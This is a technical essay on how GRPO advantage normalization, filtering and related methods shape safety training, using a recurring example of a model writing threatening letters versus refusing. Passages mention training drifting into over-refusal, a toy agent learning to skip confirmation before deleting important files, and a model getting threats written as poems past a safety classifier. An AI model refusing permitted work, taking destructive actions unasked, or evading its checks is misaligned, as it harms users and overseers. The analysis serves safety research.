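Testing the safety score alone would discard the eight letters, but it would also discard nearly every harmless prompt in the data set, because the responses to a request for a cake recipe, for instance, are all safe. The run would lose its training in helpfulness and could drift towards refusing too much. A workable test would have to drop a group when every response is unsafe and otherwise keep it if the total reward varies. Giving helpfulness credit only to safe responses is simpler. All eight letters then earn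 0, and the ordinary test on the total reward drops them.

Continuous safety scores cause a different problem, because exact ties are so rare with a reward model that the filter would hardly ever discard a group, and the run would behave like plain GRPO. The scores of the eight near-tied letters from the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.0033, thousands of times larger than the threshold of one millionth in *ReToolSQL*, so the group stays in the batch and the politer letter still gets its full-sized advantage.

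A larger threshold could fix this, but it would have to suit the reward model's scale and noise. It is simpler to label each response safe or unsafe, with a cutoff of 0.5 for instance, and keep the group only if it contains both. The trainer could still use the continuous scores to compute the advantages.

Chen and colleagues filter the responses within each group by pairing the highest advantage with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest and so on, then keeping the pairs with the widest gaps. Because they measure the gaps after standardization, a nearly tied group looks as varied as one with a real difference in safety. For groups that are entirely unsafe, they use a separate mechanism to supply safe responses.

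### Sampling until a safe response appears

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, object that filtering is passive. The trainer spends compute generating responses that it then discards, and if it keeps discarding the hard prompts, the model never learns to solve them. They argue that most all-wrong groups occur because the trainer samples too few responses. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5 per cent of a set of problems on a single attempt, but 81.3 per cent at least once in 256 attempts.

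To address this, they draw more samples for prompts where successes are rare. One version keeps sampling a prompt until it has collected a set number of correct responses. Another estimates each prompt's success rate from its recent history and samples in inverse proportion to the square root of that estimate. A prior keeps the estimate above zero, so a run of failures can't cut a prompt off. With the same total number of samples, they report that training converged up to twice as fast as with fixed-size groups.

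The objection applies equally to plain GRPO and the filter, since neither learns from a group with no safe response. The filter and adaptive sampling need about the same number of responses, but adaptive sampling can generate them all in one visit to the prompt. If a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of a safe response, the filter needs 104 responses on average for each group of eight it keeps, and sampling until the first safe response takes 100. With fixed groups of eight and only four visits to that prompt in the whole run, the chance of getting any safe response is 27 per cent.

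For a prompt that always draws the threatening letter, dynamic sampling is better than discarding the prompt, provided that the model can write a refusal at all. It helps much less with rare violations. If the model writes the letter once in a thousand attempts, a trainer that stops after four safe responses will nearly always stop after four attempts, with no violation among them. To find the letter, it would also have to keep sampling until a violation appeared, which would take about a thousand responses.

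The theory behind the method has the same emphasis. Xiong, Ye and colleagues derive it from the objective of maximizing the average of log p instead of p. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.18 to that objective, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04. The arcsine objective of GRPO with large groups increases more for the second improvement than for the first.

### Does the filter favour penalties over rewards?

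Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that averaging over only the groups the filter keeps, instead of all groups, multiplies the average advantage of a correct response by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of a wrong response by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). Here G is the number of responses per group and p is the probability that a response is correct. With G = 8 and p = 0.1, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92. The researchers infer that on hard prompts the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it sampled and makes too little use of the rare correct ones.

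The factors are right, but the inference doesn't follow from them. The difference comes only from leaving the all-wrong groups out of the average, as with the claim that group-relative advantages are biased. The filter doesn't change the advantages inside a mixed group, where the total push towards correct responses equals the total push away from wrong ones.

Their remedy may work for other reasons. It doubles the advantage of every correct response in groups where fewer than half are correct. After 200 training steps with 16 responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base each averaged about five points more on seven mathematics benchmarks than with the best of GRPO, DAPO and a third variant. In safety training, the same change would raise the advantage of the refusal in a group of one refusal and seven letters from +2.65 to +5.29. It would also double the advantage of a letter that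 the classifier had mislabelled as safe. When few responses are truly safe, such errors can make up a large share of the responses labelled safe.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and reports that DAPO did best with dynamic sampling switched off. With dynamic sampling on, the training objective was higher, but accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps, and each step took over 25 per cent longer. Together with the two-point difference in verl's reproduction, this suggests that the gain Yu and colleagues measured doesn't carry over reliably to other setups.

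Lian, however, describes a different rule. In his example, dynamic sampling removes all the correct responses to a prompt, so a poor response gets a positive advantage if it beats the other poor ones. DAPO keeps or discards whole groups. It keeps a group, with every response in it, only when the number of correct responses is strictly between 0 and G. The confusion may come from a line of the published pseudocode that filters out a symbol for a single output, although the text beside the formula describes filtering out prompts.

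Lian based his training on verl, whose filter works on whole groups, so his measurements may well reflect the correct rule even though his explanation doesn't. With binary rewards, his example couldn't produce the harm he describes, because the remaining wrong responses would all have the same reward and therefore zero advantage. That harm requires graded rewards and a group with no good response, such as the eight threatening letters scored for helpfulness.

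## What does removing the standard deviation do to the safety signal?

Dr. GRPO drops the division by σ, so each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), arguing that a policy gradient needs a baseline but no separate rescaling for each prompt.

Dr. GRPO also removes a second division. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by the response's own length, so the push on a single token differs between the two methods:

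$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma\,|y_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{r_i-\mu}{L}$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and L is a constant, such as the longest response the trainer allows.

The length term matters for safety because refusals are often short and violations long. Suppose each refusal in the seven-to-one group has 50 tokens and the threatening letter has 400. Under the original loss, each refusal token gets +0.0076 and each letter token −0.0066, so the push per token is slightly weaker against the letter than towards a refusal. Without the length term, the push per token against the letter is seven times as strong as the push towards a refusal. The original loss also pushes less per token against longer violations, so a 100-token letter gets four times the push per token of a 400-token one. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about wrong answers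 in mathematics.

### Separating the two changes

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with a binary reward. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, while maintaining accuracy. A second comparison, on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, had similar results.

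Every Dr. GRPO run removed both length normalization and division by σ, so the experiments can't show what removing σ contributed. The shorter wrong answers are expected from removing length normalization. The case against σ rests on the derivation, which shows that dividing by σ gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. The paper's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, has no GRPO counterpart trained the same way.

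Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps with each of two variants of GRPO. The first replaced the length term with a constant, and the second, Dr. GRPO, also dropped σ. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, against 52.6 for a single run of standard GRPO. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so a gain this small could be chance.

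Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, found that 7-billion-parameter models averaged 37.6 per cent with GRPO and 37.4 per cent with Dr. GRPO over six mathematics benchmarks. In Ge and colleagues' runs, dividing by σ gave better results at 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. With binary rewards, removing σ has had little effect on final accuracy in larger models.

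### One violation in eight, both ways

Uniform groups still produce no gradient, because their mean-centred advantages are zero with or without the division.

In the seven-to-one group, the rules differ in how they treat the size of the penalty:

| Penalty for the letter | Letter, standardized | Each refusal, standardized | Letter, mean-centred | Each refusal, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
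| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| 10 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −8.75 | +1.25 |

At a penalty of 1, mean-centring pushes against the letter about a third as hard as standardizing does. The two push equally hard at a penalty of about 3, and above that mean-centring pushes harder.

A higher learning rate could make up the missing factor of three, so the strength of a rare violation's update relative to other updates matters more. A seven-to-one group's update is 66 per cent as strong as a four-to-four group's with the division, and 44 per cent as strong without it. Dividing by σ therefore gives the stronger signal against rare violations if every violation carries the same penalty and the reward includes nothing else.

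Removing σ also shrinks updates from groups with nearly tied rewards. The slightly politer letter among eight gets an advantage of +0.00875 instead of +2.65. Its update therefore has less influence on a batch that also contains real differences in safety, but it is no more accurate, because its noise shrinks by the same factor as its signal.

### How much of the penalty reaches the model

Hou points out that rescaling the whole gradient does not affect the Adam optimizer, on which AdamW is based. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If a run trains only on safety and a developer raises every penalty from 1 to 10, all the gradients grow tenfold and the optimizer cancels most of the increase.

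A larger penalty therefore matters mainly when it changes the size of some updates relative to others. With mean-centred advantages, a penalty of 100 for weapon instructions outweighs a penalty of 1 for an insult, and both can be weighed against a helpfulness reward. AdamW still limits the effect, because at its usual settings a gradient far larger than all the earlier ones moves a parameter by only about three times the learning rate in that step.

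The same rescaling limits the protection against near-ties. If every group is nearly tied for many batches in a row, the running measure shrinks too, and the steps grow back towards their usual size. A run that refuses almost perfectly under a continuous safety score could still drift on noise, with or without σ.

Removing the division by σ also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward signal if the KL coefficient stays the same, because dividing by σ at least doubles that signal when rewards are between 0 and 1.

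### A rare disaster against a frequent small gain

The strongest argument for removing σ concerns behaviour that usually earns a small reward but occasionally a large penalty. Suppose an agent can ask for confirmation before deleting files, which earns 0, or skip the question. On nine prompts in ten, the files are disposable and skipping earns 1 for speed. On the tenth, they matter and skipping earns −100. The agent can't tell these prompts apart, and skipping earns −9.1 on average.

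Take groups in which one response skips and seven ask:

| | Nine prompts in ten | One prompt in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for skipping | +1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| Standardized advantage | +2.65 | −2.65 | +2.12 |
| Mean-centred advantage | +0.875 | −87.5 | −7.96 |

Removing the standard deviation gives the average advantage the right sign. Dividing by it trains the agent to skip the question, because the division discards the size of the reward differences in each group and keeps only their direction.

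*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports this kind of error in models that forecast random events. An overconfident forecast is a similar gamble because it scores slightly better when right and far worse when wrong. The paper shows that standardization overestimates the advantage of overconfident forecasts, and that this error grows as the model becomes more overconfident. Without division by the standard deviation, the estimates were approximately unbiased up to a constant factor, and the trained models made well-calibrated forecasts.

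Gao and colleagues also found that dividing by the standard deviation can change where training ends up, as well as how fast it gets there. They gave a bonus for diverse answers, so each response's reward depended on the rest of its group. They calculated that standardization would move the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction. On a task of matching survey opinions, the standardized version did slightly worse with four responses per group and about the same with two.

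### When removing σ weakens the signal

Without σ, a small-scale reward can be outweighed by a large-scale one. In the *GDPO* tool-calling experiment, the model trained without σ produced no correctly formatted output, whereas the untrained model had used the right format 4.7 per cent of the time. Average accuracy barely changed, at 29.3 per cent without σ and 30.2 per cent with it.

A safety reward of 0 or 1 could have the same problem next to a helpfulness reward from 0 to 10. In a group of eight where only safety differs, a lone violation has a mean-centred advantage of −0.875. In a group of eight where only helpfulness differs, a response that earns 10 while the rest earn 0 has an advantage of +8.75. A developer can correct this by giving safety a larger weight, which has its intended effect once σ is gone. The weight has to reflect how often violations occur as well as how bad they are.

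Classifier errors also affect the two rules differently. Hou reversed 10 per cent of the training verdicts at random, and two runs achieved 91 and 106 per cent of the accuracy gain from training with correct verdicts. Random reversals at that rate shrink the expected reward gap between a right and a wrong answer to 80 per cent of its true size, but Hou argues that standardization cancels the shrinkage exactly.

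Dividing by the standard deviation σ cancels a reduction in the rewards only if every reward shrinks by the same factor. When the classifier reverses a verdict, the reward is still zero or one, so a group's σ does not shrink to 80 per cent. With groups of eight, the average mean-centred update falls to 80 per cent of its error-free size for every prompt, and the optimizer largely cancels this uniform change. The average standardized update falls to 80 per cent for a prompt with a violation rate of 50 per cent, but to about 71 per cent for one with a rate of 1 per cent. Classifier mistakes therefore reduce the extra weight that standardization gives to rare violations. Neither rule removes the noise that the wrong verdicts add.

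### A simulation of three rules

Bay and Yearick compared GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO's filter in a simulated training run. Each of the 6,000 prompts has a single parameter that sets its success rate, and the starting rates come from the solve rates recorded in Big-Math. At each of 150 steps, the simulation draws eight right-or-wrong results for every prompt, computes their advantages under one of the rules, and updates the prompt's parameter with the resulting gradient.

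GRPO raised the average success rate to 0.99 on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. DAPO's filter was fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as much sampling, most of it on very easy and very hard prompts.

The gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO comes from their update sizes. Dr. GRPO's updates fall furthest short of GRPO's when only one response in eight succeeds. If success means a safe response, the simulation suggests that dividing by the standard deviation helps on prompts where the model rarely refuses.

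Part of that gap may come from Dr. GRPO taking shorter steps on every mixed group, because Bay and Yearick don't mention raising its learning rate to compensate. In real training, a developer would tune the learning rate, and AdamW would cancel much of the difference in step size.

The simulation has a single parameter per prompt, which also leaves out most of what makes safety training hard. Each update can change only that parameter, so the model can't mistakenly learn a superficial feature of the sampled refusals. The simulation has no response lengths, KL penalty or classifier errors. Its rewards are binary, so it has no near-ties or penalties of different sizes, the two cases where removing σ should help most.

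The simulation is also weak evidence about prompts that the model never answers safely. In Big-Math, 4 per cent of problems have a recorded solve rate of zero, which is about a sixth of the hardest quarter. GRPO could not have raised the quarter's average to 0.99 if those prompts had stayed at zero, so the simulation must have started them slightly above zero.

### A driving planner with graded rewards

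The most direct evidence that σ can weaken a safety signal comes from self-driving cars. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, trained a small model to plan a car's path. The model predicts movements in half-second steps, much as a language model predicts tokens. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used GRPO to teach it explicit rules, sampling four paths per traffic scene.

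The reward for each step is a weighted score for comfort, speed, progress and distance from other cars, but it is zero if the car collides or leaves the road.

After the imitation stage, nearly 80 per cent of groups contained no safety violation. The rewards in those groups still differed, because some paths were more comfortable or made faster progress. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02 in a group where only comfort varies and 0.4 in a group that includes a collision. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the two updates about the same size. Because there are about four times as many safe groups as unsafe ones, comfort then makes up most of the training signal.

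Tang and colleagues replaced σ with a constant c, the same for every group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{c}, \qquad c = 0.1$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, the collision group in the example gets twenty times the push of the comfort group. This method, called Variance-Decoupled GRPO, uses the mean-centred advantage of Dr. GRPO with an added constant, which compensates for the missing division so that the KL penalty doesn't overwhelm the reward signal.

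They tested the planners in nuPlan, a driving simulator that scores 15-second drives from 0 to 100:

| Score | Imitation only | GRPO | Constant c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Keeping a safe time gap | 90.04 | 91.57 | 95.02 |
| Staying on the road | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 |
| Obeying speed limits | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Making progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |
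| Overall, other cars replay recorded paths | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
| Overall, other cars react | 82.81 | 88.35 | 90.04 |

Standard GRPO improved speed compliance and progress but made collision avoidance worse than before reinforcement learning. Replacing the standard deviation with a constant reduced the shortfall from a perfect collision score from 6.1 points to 2.7, but progress fell by about two points. Tang and colleagues also report that their rule cut the share of unsafe groups from 6.7 to 4.7 per cent.

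Changing σ to 0.1 also strengthens the reward signal relative to the KL penalty in any group whose σ is above 0.1, so some of the gain could come from a stronger signal overall. The stable results for values of c from 0.0001 to 0.1 are evidence against this. The comparison has no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

The planner has about 5 million parameters and gets its rewards from fixed rules, so the size of the effect may differ in a language model with a learned safety classifier. The mechanism should still apply wherever rewards differ within all-safe groups, as they do when the total includes a helpfulness score. With a purely binary safety reward, all-safe groups produce no update, so they can't outweigh the unsafe ones.

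### Other denominators

Several methods keep a division but change what they divide by. The table applies three of them, along with Dr. GRPO, to the seven-to-one group and to the eight nearly tied letters:

| Denominator | Lone letter, penalty 1 | Lone letter, penalty 10 | Slightly politer letter among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's σ (GRPO) | −2.65 | −2.65 | +2.65 |
| None (Dr. GRPO) | −0.875 | −8.75 | +0.009 |
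| Constant of 0.1 (*Plan-R1*) | −8.75 | −87.5 | +0.09 |
| Group's mean absolute deviation | −4.00 | −4.00 | +4.00 |

A fourth option is to use one σ for each minibatch, the portion of a batch used for one update. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning models, describes subtracting each group's mean and then dividing by the standard deviation of all the advantages in the minibatch. Mistral also filtered out uniform groups and removed the KL penalty.

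Not dividing by each group's standard deviation keeps the relative sizes of rewards within a minibatch. Mistral gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the user's language throughout. When the responses in a group differ only in whether they earn the language reward, their advantages are a ninth as large as when they differ in the same pattern only in correctness. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would make the advantages equal in the two cases.

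One large penalty can still distort a minibatch when its groups share a standard deviation σ. For example, a minibatch might have eight groups of eight responses with binary rewards, seven split evenly and one with a single violation. If the penalty for that violation is 1, responses in the evenly split groups get advantages of about ±1.04. Raising it to 100 increases the shared σ from 0.48 to 11.7 and reduces those advantages to about ±0.04. The violation's own advantage is −7.5, so most of its extra weight comes from shrinking the other groups' advantages. If every group in the minibatch is nearly tied, the shared σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns noise into a full-sized update again. Dividing by a constant avoids both problems at this stage, although AdamW still rescales the update afterwards.

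Mistral compared dividing the advantage by the group's σ, dividing it by the minibatch's σ and not dividing it at all, and found no significant difference. It trained on mathematics and code, where correctness determines most of the reward, so the test doesn't cover rare violations with large penalties.

Durian, a method by Li and colleagues, shares σ among prompts of similar difficulty. For a model that reads images, it sorts the prompts into classes twice, once by the visual complexity of the image and once by the model's confidence in its responses. Each class has one σ, computed from all the rewards in that class. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the two class-based advantages and the ordinary GRPO advantage.

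Adding Durian to GRPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 56.9 to 59.2 per cent, and adding it to DAPO raised the average from 57.3 to 59.3. The 11.3 per cent improvement in the paper is relative to the untrained model. Li and colleagues did not compare Durian with Dr. GRPO, so the results don't show whether a shared σ is better than none.

In safety training, a shared σ could put more weight on rare violations than GRPO does. If a class of prompts has a violation rate of 1 per cent, the σ of all its binary rewards is about 0.1, and a lone violation among eight responses gets an advantage of −8.8 instead of −2.65. A very large group would give a similarly heavy weight, but would need more sampling. The ordinary GRPO term in the sum would still enlarge small differences between nearly tied rewards, though with a smaller weight.

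Dai and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. For binary rewards this equals 2σ². The mean-centred update has strength σ², so dividing by 2σ² gives every group with both safe and unsafe responses a strength of one half. One unsafe response among eight then produces as strong an update as an even split, unlike in GRPO or Dr. GRPO.

Dai and colleagues object that GRPO gives hard prompts too little weight, whereas Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, object that it gives them too much. Both objections can hold because they measure weight differently. A seven-to-one group produces a smaller GRPO update than an evenly split group, but that update is still too large relative to the true gradient of the success rate.

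In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, switching to the mean absolute deviation raised the average score by 0.94 points. A second change, which gives extra weight to prompts with a low success rate, added 1.14 more. In safety training, the second change would give more weight to prompts on which the model usually breaks the rule than to those on which it breaks the rule once in eight attempts.

Dividing by the mean absolute deviation has the same weaknesses as GRPO with graded rewards. It cancels the size of a penalty, and it enlarges a near-tie even more than σ does, because one outlier among eight responses always gets an advantage of 4.

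## Can a group of only unsafe responses be made to teach something?

If a group consists of eight threatening letters that all earn a reward of 0, changing the denominator of the advantage has no effect because the numerator is still 0. A remedy that keeps the group has to compare its responses with something outside it.

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, rewrite GRPO's objective in the same form as Bay and Yearick's formula, but with clipping included, so it also covers the later gradient steps on the same batch. For binary rewards, and leaving out the KL penalty, one group's objective is

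$$J = \sigma\,(\bar\rho_{\text{safe}} - \bar\rho_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here ρ is the clipped ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged separately over the safe responses and over the violations. Eight unsafe letters again provide neither a strength for the update nor a safe average to move towards. A constant or an imaginary reward can restore the strength, but restoring the direction requires an actual safe response.

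### Comparing each reward with a constant

A fixed reference replaces the group mean with a constant. Nie and colleagues use one half and double the result:

$$\hat{A}_i = 2r_i - 1$$

A safe response then gets +1 and a violation gets −1, regardless of the other responses in the group. Eight unsafe letters each get −1, and training makes all of them less likely.

Nie and colleagues prove that this push helps on average. Averaged over the model's violations, the direction s equals −∇p/(1 − p), so with an advantage of −1 the average update from an all-unsafe group is ∇p/(1 − p). Such groups occur with probability (1 − p)^G. Multiplying the two gives their contribution to the expected update:

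$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^G\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a group contains at least one safe response. On average, penalizing all-unsafe groups therefore makes the next group more likely to be mixed.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem. The chance of getting at least one safe response in a group rises exactly when p, the chance that a single response is safe, rises. The average update therefore points along ∇p, as it already does with mean-centred advantages. On a prompt where the model never refuses, ∇p is zero, so the penalty only shifts probability among unsafe responses.

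The fixed reference also adds noise. At p = 0.01, a baseline equal to the true success rate would give each letter an advantage of −0.02 on the same doubled scale, while the fixed reference gives it −1, which is fifty times as large. The excess averages out over many groups, but a training run may use the prompt only four times.

The measured gains are still large. In Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs with groups of four, the fixed reference averaged 73.8 per cent, compared with 28.4 for GRPO and 25.5 for the untrained model. With groups of eight the gap was much smaller, at 85.8 against 81.7 per cent, though every run with the fixed reference beat every run without it. The paper calls its baseline DrGRPO, but the baseline still divides by σ, so the experiment doesn't compare a fixed reference with the mean-centred advantage.

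They attribute the gain to the uniform groups, and one comparison supports this. A variant that gave responses in uniform groups only ±1/G still scored 45.9 per cent, even though its average update was smaller than GRPO's.

The 256-token limit on answers probably explains much of the size of the gap, though. In the separate test with a 512-token limit and one trained model per method, GRPO scored 85.3 per cent and the fixed reference 93.2, a gap of eight points instead of 45. If most all-wrong groups consist of unfinished answers, nearly any shift away from them favours shorter answers. A penalty on the whole group can then teach the model to write shorter answers, but a safety violation rarely has such a simple fix.

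The results also varied by task and model. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, the fixed reference averaged 29.3 per cent over three runs and GRPO averaged 32.3. One of the fixed-reference runs reached 43.4 per cent, while the other two stayed below 24. The weakest model in the study solved 17.4 per cent of GSM8K both before and after training, as one would expect where ∇p is close to zero.

Other researchers found that fixed penalties can make training unstable. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and right answers 0.1. One run collapsed, and the number of problems the model fully solved fell sharply. Xiong, Yao and colleagues had seen the same kind of damage from all-wrong groups under Reinforce.

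### Adding imaginary rewards

Nan and colleagues wanted a signal from all-wrong groups without giving up the division by σ. Their method, also called NGRPO, pretends that every group contains one more response with the highest possible reward, r_max. It computes the mean and the standard deviation over all G + 1 rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu'}{\sigma' + \varepsilon}, \qquad \mu' = \frac{r_{\max} + \sum_j r_j}{G+1}$$

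Nobody writes the extra response. It exists only as a number in the statistics, and no gradient flows from it.

Adding an imaginary reward of 1 to a group of eight unsafe responses, each with a reward of 0, makes the mean 1/9 and the standard deviation σ′ 0.314, so each response gets an advantage of −0.354. In a group of G unsafe responses, each gets −1/√G. When all eight responses are safe, the imaginary reward equals the real ones and every advantage stays at zero.

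He and colleagues add imaginary rewards only to uniform groups, in a method called Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). It acts when the Advantage Collapse Rate of a batch exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training. The number of imaginary rewards, K, is G times the square root of the collapse rate, rounded up. Their values depend on the kind of group:

$$\text{all unsafe: } 0.1\cdot\frac{K-k+1}{K} \qquad\quad \text{all safe: } 1-\frac{k}{K+1} \qquad (k = 1,\dots,K)$$

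The advantages have the desired signs. In an all-unsafe group, the imaginary rewards are above the real rewards of 0, which raises the mean and gives every real response a negative advantage. In an all-safe group, they are below the real rewards of 1, so every real response gets a positive advantage. The constant 0.1 has little effect because dividing by the new standard deviation cancels it.

With just over half of a batch's groups uniform and eight responses per group, K is 6. The rules then compare as follows, with the advantage of a safe response first and that of a violation second:

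| Group of eight | GRPO | Fixed reference | NGRPO | AVSPO, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe | 0 | −1 | −0.35 | −0.73 |
| One safe, seven unsafe | +2.65, −0.38 | +1, −1 | +1.87, −0.53 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| Seven safe, one unsafe | +0.38, −2.65 | +1, −1 | +0.35, −2.83 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| All safe | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.73 |

In a uniform group, the method of He et al. gives every real response the same advantage, although they describe it as restoring the diversity of rewards. It works as a fixed reference with an adjustable strength, as does NGRPO on an all-unsafe group.

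NGRPO also changes the advantages in mixed groups. With one refusal and seven letters, it cuts the push towards the refusal by 29 per cent and raises the push against each letter by 41 per cent. The advantages then sum to less than zero, which favours varied responses over repeating the one refusal. Nan and colleagues offset this by clipping updates from negative advantages more tightly than those from positive ones.

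In the NGRPO experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH and scored by its chance of solving a problem within k attempts, combined over values of k from 1 to 256. On AIME 2025, NGRPO scored 31.3 and GRPO 28.3. A version with the imaginary reward and the uneven clipping, but without the all-wrong groups, scored 30.5. The all-wrong groups therefore supplied about a quarter of the gain there, and about a third on the AMC competition benchmark. The rest came from changes to mixed groups.

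AVSPO's ablation found a larger benefit from using uniform groups. On MATH-500, over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, GRPO scored 58.6 per cent. The score rose to 63.2 when AVSPO was applied only to all-wrong groups, 60.8 when it was applied only to all-correct groups, and 67.2 when it was applied to both. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AVSPO scored 74.1 per cent against 68.3 for DAPO's filter, which also needed 1.8 times as much sampling. But the same training reduced performance on easier problems under every method. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 86.3 per cent of GSM8K problems before this training, 65.3 per cent after GRPO and 69.7 per cent after AVSPO.

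*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) gets a similar result by putting a Bayesian prior on the success rate of prompts with uniform groups. The prior made gradients about 1.5 times as large and raised accuracy.

With a continuous safety score, NGRPO's imaginary reward also keeps GRPO from exaggerating small differences between responses. NGRPO was designed with binary rewards, which gave no reason to look for this effect. For the eight near-tied letters, with scores of 0.02 and 0.03, GRPO gives the politer one an advantage of +2.65. Adding an imaginary reward of 1 to the group raises the standard deviation, σ′, to 0.308, so the politer letter gets −0.33 and the others get −0.36.

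The same formula also penalizes safe responses. Eight refusals that all score 0.98 also get −0.354 each, because the division cancels the size of the gap to 1. Training would reduce their probability as strongly as that of eight letters that score 0. A developer with a continuous score would have to label responses safe or unsafe before applying NGRPO.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

Constants and imaginary rewards treat all tokens of a response alike. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, vary the push within the response. They measure the entropy H_t at each token, which is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it was almost certain. In uniform groups, token t of a response gets

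$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{all correct} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k - H_t) & \text{all wrong} \end{cases}$$

Mixed groups keep the usual GRPO advantage. The reasoning is that a solution branches at uncertain tokens. Training should reinforce those tokens most in correct answers and avoid penalizing them in wrong ones, so that the model can still reach those points and take another path.

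Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, this raised accuracy over GRPO by 2.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points for an 8-billion one. The ablation on the smaller model used three benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy-guided advantages | 49.9% |
| Without all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| Without all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| Plain +1 and −1 in uniform groups | 46.9% |
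| GRPO | 46.8% |

Using plain +1 and −1 rewards, which applies the fixed reference only to uniform groups, gained almost nothing here. The entropy version is also sensitive to its scale, α. It did best at α = 0.1, and its lead over GRPO disappeared at 0.05 and 0.3.

Le and colleagues list safety alignment among the settings where extending the method remains an open challenge. The token weights may not suit it, because they penalize the model less where it nearly refused. Suppose α is 0.1 and the most uncertain token in a threatening letter has an entropy of 2. A token with zero entropy gets −0.2, while a token where the model was equally likely to start the letter or refuse has an entropy of 0.69 and gets −0.13. The weights suit safety better in an all-safe group, where a refusal that was a close call gets a stronger push at the point of decision than a routine one.

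Two other methods look for a signal in the model's own behaviour. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reweights all-wrong groups by confidence, after finding that nearly 45 per cent of groups of 16 were all wrong early in training and about 35 per cent at the end. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adapts the sampling temperature on prompts that keep producing uniform groups. A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities, so rarer responses turn up more often. If a refusal has a probability of 1 per cent and the rest of the distribution is concentrated on one kind of letter, a temperature of 2 could raise the refusal to around 7 per cent, and the chance that a group of eight contains one from 8 to about 43 per cent. This yields a real safe response, provided that the model can produce one.

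### Where the probability goes

Pushing down eight letters lowers their probability and raises the probability of other responses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how that increase is distributed. A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. When training penalizes a sampled token, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

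Training on only wrong answers works well in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and it scored 75.7 per cent on MATH, against 76.3 for GRPO and 63.2 for the untrained model. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) generalises from results like this one. It argues that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses cannot be, and that as training removes errors, probability moves to the remaining responses, which are increasingly good ones.

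A small example shows when that argument fails. Suppose the model answers the letter prompt in four ways, each with its own score. In 43 per cent of groups all eight responses are blunt threats. The table shows the effect of giving each of them −1 and taking one deliberately large step (the score changes are ten times the gradient):

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt threat | 90% | 67.3% |
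| Veiled threat | 6% | 22.2% |
| Threat written as a poem | 3% | 8.2% |
| Refusal | 1% | 2.2% |

The probability of a blunt threat fell by almost 23 percentage points, but the probability of a refusal rose by little more than one, so the violation rate fell only from 99 to 97.8 per cent. If the classifier fails to recognise threats written in verse, the measured violation rate will fall further than the true one, and training will reinforce the poem in the next group that contains one.

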